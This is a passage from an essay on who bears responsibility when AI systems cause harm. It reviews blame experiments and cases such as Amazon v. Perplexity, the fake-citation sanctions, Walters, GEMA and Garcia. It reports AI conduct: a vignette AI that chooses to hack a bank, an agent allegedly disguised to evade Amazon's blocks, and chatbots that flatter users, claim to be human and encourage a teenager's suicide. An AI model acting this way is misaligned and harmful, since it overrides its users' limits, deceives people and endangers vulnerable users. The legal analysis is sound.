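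Study 5 left out the developer and divided the AI into two components. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. When the system chose to hack, participants rated blame at 79.3 for the agentic tool, 69.9 for the language model and 28.2 for Brown. When Brown ordered the hacking, they rated it at 92.9 for him and a little under 50 for each component.

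The agentic tool received more blame than the language model, which is odd because the language model had worked out the plan. Carro and Lagnado point to research on chains of human actors, which found that people usually see the person closest to the harm as more of a cause than the person who instigated it.

Brown's low rating may matter more in practice. He made the same vague request as in Study 2, where people who read about a single AI gave him a blame rating of 49.7. The events were nearly the same, because many AI agents already have components like these. Describing the system in more detail seems to have lowered his rating by more than twenty points. The comparison is again between separately recruited groups, but it suggests that a description can affect blame without making the system sound more human.

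### Changing only the words

Grammar can affect blame even when no machine is involved. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which people read about a woman who accidentally set a tablecloth on fire. Those who read that she "toppled the candle" blamed her more and held her liable for more money than those who read that "the candle toppled".

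The best-known AI experiment of this kind was about art. In 2018 the auction house Christie's promoted *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by an algorithm, as the creation of an AI and sold it for $432,500. All of the money went to the Paris collective Obvious, though it had apparently reused code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based the stories in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* on this case. Some participants read about a tool that a human artist used, and others about an AI artist with human-like qualities. In some stories the work sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI and of several people, and also divided the award or fine among the people.

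Participants who read about an AI artist held the human artist less responsible, and held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. They also gave the artist a smaller share of the money and the technologist a larger one. Overall, participants still held the artist more responsible than any other human.

If the artist corresponds to the user of a language model and the technologist to its developer, the agent framing moved responsibility from the user towards the developer. Critics of human-like language usually fear the opposite. A plausible reason for the shift is that when the artist seems to have done less, people give more credit or blame to whoever built the system.

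However, the experiment is six years old and concerned an image generator, and few people then had used anything like a modern chatbot. The agent version used more human-like language, but the AI in it also acted more independently, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference caused the result.

Petersen and Almor came closer to testing wording alone, and they used a language model. Their participants, 122 students at the University of South Carolina, read about a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The instrument version put the recommendation first, presented it as generated by Dr. A.I., and did not mention an error.

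The average ratings were almost identical. On a responsibility scale from 1 to 100, the company received 72.1 in the agent version and 69.3 in the instrument version, while the AI received 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. Petersen and Almor argue that these averages are misleading because the answers clustered at a few points on the scale. Using a statistical model that accounted for people's experience with AI, they estimated that agent wording reduced the responsibility people assigned to the company and increased the responsibility assigned to the AI only among people with little experience.

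They conclude that agent wording is dangerous because it can stop people holding companies to account. The evidence seems too weak to support that. The median ratings barely differed, and the company's average rating was slightly higher under agent wording. Both versions also ended with the victims' families preparing to sue the company, which may have prompted readers of either version to blame it.

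A much larger experiment found little or no immediate effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans. Most of them read seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about language models or recommendation systems, which the researchers had edited to sound more or less human-like. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

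Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Hou and colleagues compared how much the rankings changed in each group. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another and so can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

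For the two technologies together, the data favoured little or no effect on how much responsibility people assigned to any party. Among the 337 people who read about language models, the data favoured no effect on the developer's or deployer's responsibility but were inconclusive about the user and the AI. The result is moderate evidence against the theory that human-like language protects companies from blame, at least when people read it only once.

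Hou and colleagues also checked whether reading could change people's opinions about AI. They gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and these readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and about safety testing. But their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. The check therefore shows that a single reading can change some opinions about AI, but not that it can change these rankings. Ranking three parties without ties may be too crude a measure to detect small shifts in blame.

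The two experiments also varied the wording in different places. Petersen and Almor changed the sentence describing the harm, while Hou and colleagues changed general articles and then gave everyone the same scenarios, in which a chatbot "gives incorrect information". Readers may forget an article's style by the time they judge an accident. Neither experiment tested years of exposure to human-like language, which Hou and colleagues accept could have a larger effect.

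### Who is willing to blame a machine?

Participants in Petersen and Almor's study disagreed widely about how much to blame the AI, which the average rating of about 49 doesn't show. The most common rating was 0, followed by 50 and then 100. Some people seem to think that blaming a chatbot makes no sense, while others give it the maximum rating.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, on how people assign blame for harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants blamed both developers and users heavily. Their blame for developers depended largely on whether the decision seemed unfair, and their blame for users more on how harmful it seemed. When a system explained its decision in openly discriminatory terms, such as by referring to race or gender, people blamed the humans more but did not blame the machine more.

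Whether participants blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought machines could be blamed at all. Those who thought so blamed it as much as they blamed the humans, and the rest mostly did not blame it. Lima and colleagues also tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed, but their description of it did not change that impression. Small changes of wording may have had such weak effects on blame partly because a few words are unlikely to change someone's mind about whether a machine can deserve blame.

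Psychologists usually divide mind perception, the tendency to credit something with a mind, into agency (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel). Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, argues that experience matters for blame too, because understanding other people's feelings is part of understanding what it means to harm them. People tend to credit AI with some agency but very little experience.

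Joo sometimes gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby to make it seem more human. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants blamed the AI considerably more when they perceived it as having a human-like mind. This perception also reduced the blame they gave the company when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

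Whether blame has to add up to 100% matters when comparing experiments. If it does, any blame given to the AI must be taken from someone else. Carro and Lagnado's participants faced no such limit, yet they still blamed the user less when another party appeared.

Earlier research also linked how much people blame a robot to how much it seems to have a mind. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes one study in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task. In another, people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had not directly contributed to the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment with mock jurors to test whether those who saw everyday AI as more human-like also blamed an AI system more.

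People may also look for signs of a company's intentions. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people about chatbot "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users. In a scenario about simulated authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. Some suspected that the company had done it on purpose. In a scenario about opaque chatbot reasoning, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Whom people blamed changed with the kind of failure, though all the scenarios concerned language models.

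### What vignettes cannot show about real disputes

Participants who rated Brown's blame did not have to make him pay or justify their ratings to other jurors. Most were Americans or Britons who take online surveys for small payments. Their answers are useful evidence of first reactions, but people may judge differently after hearing from witnesses and lawyers, or after losing money themselves.

The experiments also provide little evidence about deployers such as the travel firm. Carro and Lagnado's story has a developer and a user, but no separate company that offers the AI to customers. Petersen and Almor's Health A.I. both created and released its chatbot, and Hou and colleagues combined the developer and deployer into one option. So it is unclear how people would divide blame between a large AI company and a small business that put its own logo on the model.

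Perhaps the biggest difference is that a vignette states the facts. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew that Brown had asked only for money and that the AI had chosen to hack the bank. In a real dispute, people often disagree about what the user requested and what the AI did unprompted. Musk said that Grok made images only when users requested them, while Weatherbed said that it had produced topless videos without a request for nudity. Someone who thinks of Grok as a pen may assume that a user asked for whatever it produced, and may therefore believe Musk. Framing could therefore affect blame by changing what people think happened, and an experiment in which everyone is told the facts would miss that effect.

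## When do courts treat a model as a tool, and who then answers?

Participants in an experiment can take the facts of a story as given, but a court has to decide who did what before it can hold anyone responsible. That was difficult in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent, because the customer, the software and Perplexity's servers all contributed to each purchase.

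### How Perplexity's agent shops

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes what happens when a user who is logged in to Amazon tells the Assistant to find a toaster for under $100. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular toaster. The Assistant follows the instruction in the browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

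Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site. An agent can identify itself with a user-agent string, a short label that identifies the visiting software to a website. Perplexity declined to use one that would have identified the Assistant, and Amazon complained that it could not tell the Assistant from a human shopper. Amazon sued in November 2025, after a warning letter and technical blocks failed to keep Comet out.

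Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar Californian law, and that claim depended on the same issue.

### Why the appeal court disagreed with the district court

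On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a rival social network that accessed Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. The appeal court had held that once Facebook told Power Ventures to stop, it needed Facebook's permission too. On that reasoning, a shopper who gives Perplexity her password cannot authorize it to use her account after Amazon has told it to stop. Wu (2026) writes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that this view treats the Assistant like a friend whom the user sends to a shop and whom the shop can turn away.

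In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) thought the precedent fitted badly because Power Ventures had copied users' information into a competing service, whereas a Comet user is still shopping on Amazon. McCarthy also complained that the judge never considered whether an AI agent is more like a browser or a human assistant.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the hearing, its judges debated analogies. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Tung added that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy".

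On 4 August the court lifted the injunction. It applied the Supreme Court's 2021 definition of "access" as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers directly, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry by Perplexity. The Assistant had not accessed Amazon either, because the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The court wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it currently is. It concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

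Calling the Assistant a tool rules it out as the one who entered, but does not settle who did. Two parties can use the same tool, and the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies. Amazon argued that Perplexity acted through the Assistant by telling it where to click. The court therefore had to decide whose tool it was, and did so by tracing the messages between the computers. EFF, a digital rights group whose technical explanation the court praised, summarises the result as a finding that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. That summary understates Perplexity's role, because Perplexity's servers choose the clicks.

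The court had another reason for caution. The anti-hacking law carries criminal penalties, and under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in such laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, customers who sent it there might be guilty of helping. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the court thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that. This is a good reason to read a hacking statute narrowly, but it has no obvious bearing on who should pay if the Assistant places a mistaken order.

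The ruling concerns one element of the statute, at an early stage of the case and on the evidence so far. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. They also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000.

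Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' control over who enters their systems. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes.

### When does the provider become the actor?

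The law professor Eric Goldman published McCarthy's account of the appeal, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on his blog, and in his added comments he compares the case to two older ones. In *Cablevision*, a company offered a remote video recorder, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software ticket brokers used to buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG also kept helping the brokers, for instance by passing their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests.

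Both companies supplied a tool that customers started, but RMG also helped customers get past Ticketmaster's defences. Goldman thinks the Perplexity ruling gives courts a reason to look closely at this kind of help. A provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" would then become the legal actor. He expects courts to draw the line inconsistently and companies to spend a lot finding out where it is.

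*When the machine gets you in trouble*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, argues that courts should ask whether a company built its system to produce the result the law forbids. Its example is Aereo, which streamed television broadcasts. Subscribers chose each programme, but the Supreme Court held in 2014 that Aereo itself was performing the copyrighted works. The post attributes this to Aereo having designed its whole system around retransmitting them. Perplexity's Assistant, by contrast, can work on almost any website.

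Amazon alleges that Perplexity altered the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon began blocking it, which, if true, might put Perplexity closer to Aereo and RMG. The appeal court mentioned the dispute in a footnote but did not resolve it. If Amazon is right, Perplexity chose, without any shopper asking, to get around a restriction it knew about. That seems a better reason to hold a provider responsible than the route its messages take.

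The route a request takes to the website may matter a great deal in the next case, however. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent runs on its own virtual computer, as Wu points out, so the provider's machine, not the shopper's, would contact the website. The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's systems directly caused messages to appear on Facebook. It also left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might itself be entering the website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) both suggest that direct contact with a website's servers could change the result.

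A direct connection between an AI provider's own systems and the sites its tool visits would probably increase the provider's risk, but it is hard to see why it should make so much difference. Two people could ask their AI tools to order the same toaster in the same words, and only one of the providers might have broken a hacking law. Neither person would necessarily know where the software was running. Companies can also respond by changing only the connection, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini already advises them to avoid direct connections.

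Wu would ask whose task the agent is carrying out. An agent carrying out the user's task would share the user's permission to enter, wherever the software runs. The provider would lose that protection once it used the visit for a project of its own. This test treats the two toaster orders alike, but some agents will serve the user and the provider at once. Suppose the agent buys a suitable toaster but prefers brands that pay its provider a commission. The user gets what she asked for, but the provider also uses her account to make money, possibly without her knowledge.

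A victory for Perplexity could also hurt its users. If it is the user who accesses Amazon, the user may also be breaking Amazon's terms. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users, and Goldman wonders whether Amazon could sue users, perhaps even under the hacking laws. The judges were reluctant to make criminals of ordinary shoppers, which suggests that they would resist a hacking claim, but they did not rule one out.

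Amazon is more likely to close accounts than to sue its customers, and Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed any for using the Assistant. Still, although Perplexity had received a letter about the rules on AI agents, the legal risk now falls partly on people who have probably never read those rules.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts have had much less trouble assigning responsibility when a lawyer files a document citing court decisions that a chatbot made up. In the first prominent example, *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it generated decisions that did not exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and got the reply that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking the citations. When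 the other side could not find the cases, the lawyers at first stood by them. On 22 June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

The judge did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool for help, but he held that they remained responsible for the accuracy of what they filed. His decision depended more on who signed the filing than on who had used the tool. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, after a reasonable inquiry. LoDuca signed the filing but had not used ChatGPT, and he would have broken the same rule if Schwartz had made up the cases himself.

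The number of such cases has grown quickly. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about invented material (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The database contained an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026). A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases the same month (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). These counts include only cases that somebody noticed, so part of the increase may come from opponents and judges checking citations more often.

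Courts have since imposed harsher penalties than the fine in *Mata*. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a lawyer was fined and referred to the body that disciplines lawyers after a Florida appeal court found at least 46 hallucinations in his filings. In Massachusetts, a federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

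Courts have good practical reasons to blame the signer. A lawyer can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists, and if she doesn't look, her opponent and the judge have to. She also has professional duties to the court that the chatbot's developer does not. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that makes the duty to check explicit by requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

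A lawyer who buys a specialised product still has the duty to check its answers. She also has strong reason to do so: UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even though they retrieve real documents before answering. That finding might also be relevant if she seeks a refund from the vendor. A judge who fines her for a false citation does not decide the refund claim, because the vendor is not a party to the case. The sanctions therefore show that a person who uses a tool or signs for its output can be at fault, but they do not show that its maker is blameless.

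### A developer protected by a sceptical reader

*Walters v. OpenAI* was a defamation suit against the developer. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, the summary was accurate. He then gave it a link, which ChatGPT first warned it could not open. It later produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit did not involve Walters, and he sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

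The court gave several independent reasons, the first being that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Riehl had already seen it make things up. He also had the complaint itself. Within about an hour and a half he worked out that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. The court would not find OpenAI negligent merely for releasing a system that could make mistakes, since that would be liability without fault. Because Walters was a public figure, he had to meet a higher standard and show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Finally, Walters accepted that he had suffered no actual harm.

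This is a good result for developers, but it came from a trial court in an unusually easy case, because Riehl was a highly sceptical reader. If he had believed the summary and emailed it to Walters' employer, OpenAI would have had to rely much more on its warnings. General warnings apply equally to true and false answers, so they do not help a reader decide which ones to check. They are even less use to the person an answer defames, who may never have opened ChatGPT or agreed to its terms.

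### Two German courts that did not blame the user

Two German courts ruled differently from the Georgia court. In the better-known case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and do not store particular texts, and that users were responsible for the output because it would not exist without their prompts.

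On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich largely ruled for GEMA. It rejected the argument about prompts and held OpenAI responsible for the output (Euronews, 2025). Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's reasons. OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and designed the models' architecture. Users had contributed only simple prompts, and the models had generated the specific content.

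A user who asks for a song's lyrics chooses the song but supplies none of the words. The court's reasoning would be much weaker if she had pasted in the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to correct the spelling. The reasoning may also leave room to blame a user who works hard to get around a filter. Someone who defended Grok by comparing it to a pen would have to explain why its user, unlike a person writing with a pen, can produce text without knowing the words beforehand.

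OpenAI's argument about users also could not have defeated the whole claim. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that the court found that the models themselves contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and counted this memorisation as copying. OpenAI had done this copying before any user typed a prompt.

GEMA won only in part. The court dismissed its claims that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the judgment is not final.

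The Hamburg case, like *Walters*, concerned a false statement. Grok's account on X posted that Campact, a German campaigning association, received public money for its activities, and anyone on X could read the post. On 23 September 2025 the Regional Court of Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction that forbade xAI to spread the claim through Grok's account. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must ensure that its AI does not repeat the claim. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the status of the case as unknown, so it is unclear whether xAI has challenged the order.

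The outcome differed from *Walters* partly because the plaintiffs sought different remedies. Campact sought an order against repeating a false statement, which German law generally allows without proof that anyone was careless. Walters sought damages under American rules that make it hard for public figures to win. Campact would probably have struggled to win damages in Georgia, and Walters might well have obtained an order in Hamburg if Grok had publicly posted the same accusation about him.

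In 2026, a German court also partly granted an injunction over accusations in a search engine's AI overview, including that a company lured customers into unwanted subscriptions (Gesetze Bayern, 2026). Someone who searches for a company's name has even less influence over the answer than someone who asks a chatbot a detailed question.

### What separates these cases?

The table compares the cases by who chose the content or action, who could check it, and who could prevent the harm.

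| Case | Who chose the content or action? | Who could check it? | Who could prevent it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The user chose the task, Perplexity's servers the steps | The user, by watching the browser | The user or Perplexity | The user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon |
| Invented citations | The model made them up; a lawyer filed them | The lawyer | The lawyer, by looking them up | The lawyer pays |
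| *Walters v. OpenAI* | The model made up the accusation | Riehl, who had the real complaint | Riehl, by not publishing; OpenAI only in part | Nobody pays |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | The user named the song; OpenAI chose the training data | OpenAI, by comparing outputs with the lyrics | OpenAI | OpenAI is liable, pending appeal |
| Campact's case against xAI | The model made up the claim | Readers, with some effort | xAI | xAI must stop |

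Who chose the content does not by itself explain whom courts hold responsible. The judge in *Mata* fined the lawyers even though they wanted real cases and did not choose to invent any. Courts also do not hold a company responsible merely because it could have done something to prevent the output. OpenAI could presumably have done more to stop ChatGPT from inventing court decisions and accusations against radio hosts.

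The opportunity to check seems more important. Lawyers can look up a citation before filing it, and Riehl could compare the summary with the complaint before publishing anything, so in both cases someone could catch the error before it caused harm. Nobody could do that when Grok posted its claim about Campact, because the post was public immediately. A user who asked ChatGPT for lyrics could not prevent the copying either, even if she recognised them.

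The tool framing therefore works best when the user has a real chance to reject the output before it does harm, and good reason to know that they should. This is true of a lawyer, but a member of the public may have neither the chance nor the reason. A business that talks to customers through a chatbot is in a position closer to xAI's than to Riehl's. Developers who blame a death or injury on misuse have a harder case to make, because they may have been able to foresee the misuse.

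*Amazon v. Perplexity* fits this pattern least well. The Ninth Circuit attributed the access to the user without asking whether she had checked what the Assistant was doing, because the issue under the hacking law was entry. In a tort claim over the forty toasters, her opportunity to check would matter much more. She might have watched the Assistant fill the basket, or she might have left it unattended, since not having to watch is a large part of a shopping agent's appeal.

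## When is a language model treated as a defective product?

The lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up every case they cited, but a suicidal teenager talking to a chatbot is much less able to check or reject what it generates. Several families whose relatives died after long conversations with chatbots have sued the developers. They mostly treat the chatbot as a product and argue that its design was dangerous.

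### What does a claimant have to prove?

A claimant who relies on strict product liability must show that the thing is a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused the harm.

American law does not normally apply strict liability to services, as it does to products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the difference to the Industrial Revolution, when buyers stopped dealing directly with the people who made their goods. They could no longer judge the goods or easily find the careless step in a long production process. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers could anticipate dangers that the public could not. Someone who hires a plumber, by contrast, deals with the plumber directly and can more easily prove carelessness.

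ChatGPT resembles both a product and a service. OpenAI distributes the same system to hundreds of millions of people, as a manufacturer does, but the system writes a separate answer for each of them, as an adviser would. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A developer can also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech and therefore not a product.

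The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes three kinds of product defect. An item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a toaster with bad wiring. This rarely applies to chatbots, because users usually share the same model. A product has a design defect if every item is dangerous even when built as planned. It has a warning defect if the maker failed to disclose a risk that it knew or should have known about. Lawsuits over chatbots mostly allege design and warning defects.

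California has two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was not as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit (or risk-utility) test, a design is defective unless its benefits outweigh its risks, given the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager who has told it he plans to kill himself. The consumer-expectations test looks easy for a plaintiff to meet, because few parents who let a child use a chatbot for homework expect it to encourage suicide. The test becomes harder to meet if the teenager has said he is writing a novel, because ordinary people probably have no settled idea of how a chatbot should handle dark fiction.

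The risk-benefit test requires the family to compare the chatbot with a safer design the developer could have used, such as one that ends any conversation about suicide. But that design would also cut off nurses, bereaved parents and novelists, and possibly people in crisis who were getting good advice. OpenAI estimated in late 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. If ChatGPT responded well to 99.9% of them, nearly 1.2 million people a week would get a good response and 1,200 would get a bad one.

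A family that sues over a missing warning usually has to show that a warning would have changed what happened. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, says Mathias would not have used ChatGPT if he had known of a risk (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A jury might well believe him, though OpenAI could reply that teenagers often ignore warnings.

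### Why variable output makes the proof difficult

Proving that a language model gave a harmful answer is not enough to show which design decision led to it. A lawyer suing over a toaster can show the jury the faulty wire, but developers of language models can reply that no particular piece of programming produces a particular answer, as National Law Review notes. The same message can also get a helpful answer one day and a harmful one the next.

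Claimants have unusually good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, because the logs often preserve the whole conversation. But the logs don't contain the replies that a differently designed chatbot would have given. Experts could try to estimate how much a safer design would have helped by running the conversation many times on both designs. Suppose the actual design produced a harmful reply in 10% of runs and the safer one in 4%. The safer design would have prevented about six in ten harmful replies, which is enough if the claimant must show that the design would more likely than not have made a difference. If the safer design's rate was 7%, it would have prevented only three in ten, which would not meet that standard.

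Even this calculation is too simple, because some of the conversations lasted for months, and a different answer in the first week could have changed everything the user typed afterwards. The family also has to connect the harmful replies to the death. More than a million users a week express suicidal thoughts, and some would die by suicide even without the chatbot's influence.

Claimants respond by attacking design choices that stay the same across conversations. Lawyers for several families and users listed these choices in a November 2025 memorandum that asked for joint handling, which the San Francisco Superior Court later granted in *Order Re* (2026). The lawyers objected to human-like mannerisms, heightened flattery, pressure to keep the conversation going, constant availability, and a memory that stores intimate personal details. OpenAI's staff chose or accepted these features, whatever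 ChatGPT wrote to a particular user.

This also makes causation easier to show, especially when the complaint is that ChatGPT failed to cut off a conversation. If it had ended the conversation, it could not have produced the next harmful reply. OpenAI could still argue that the user would have opened another chatbot, but that is a more ordinary factual dispute than one about why a model produced a particular sentence.

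A court will find it harder to judge a model's design without judging its speech when the alleged defect is flattery. A company can switch off a memory feature, but flattery is a tendency that a model learns in training and that appears only in its words.

### *Garcia* and the line between design and ideas

Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies was the first American wrongful-death case against an AI company, according to her lawyers. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case before trial, so Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

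*Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out those allegations. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would think if he could come home to it right now. It urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

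The character's last message does not mention death, and someone who read it without context could take it as a line from a romance. Garcia's case therefore depended heavily on explaining why a boy would take such a line seriously, and she blamed the characters' design. The characters stammered, wrote "Uhm", and displayed dots as though they were typing. Many insisted that they were real people when users asked.

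On 21 May 2025 Judge Conway allowed most of the case to continue, including a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

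The distinction is sensible, but many complaints about chatbots fall on both sides of it. The table applies the distinction to features from *Garcia* and the later lawsuits against OpenAI.

| Complaint | Design or expression? |
|---|---|
| No cut-off after repeated talk of suicide | Design, since the developer decides when a conversation ends |
| Memory of intimate details | Design, though the harm depends on how the chatbot uses them |
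| Dots that imitate typing | Design |
| Claims to be a real person | Both: the developer could prevent them, but they are statements |
| Flattery | Both: training produces the tendency, but it exists only in the words |
| Praise for an ancient philosopher's suicide | Mainly expression, since a book could contain the same passage |

Mathias Habib's father is suing over both what ChatGPT said and what it failed to do. His lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted and described the philosopher Seneca as dying in "classic Stoic fashion". It also alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. Under Judge Conway's approach, the claim about ChatGPT's failure to act seems much less likely to be dismissed than the one about Seneca.

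Character Technologies also argued that its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words barred the whole case. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

But at that stage the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which receive constitutional protection, and she replied that it had to explain how the two were alike. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and the player's interaction with a virtual world. The company had not shown why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

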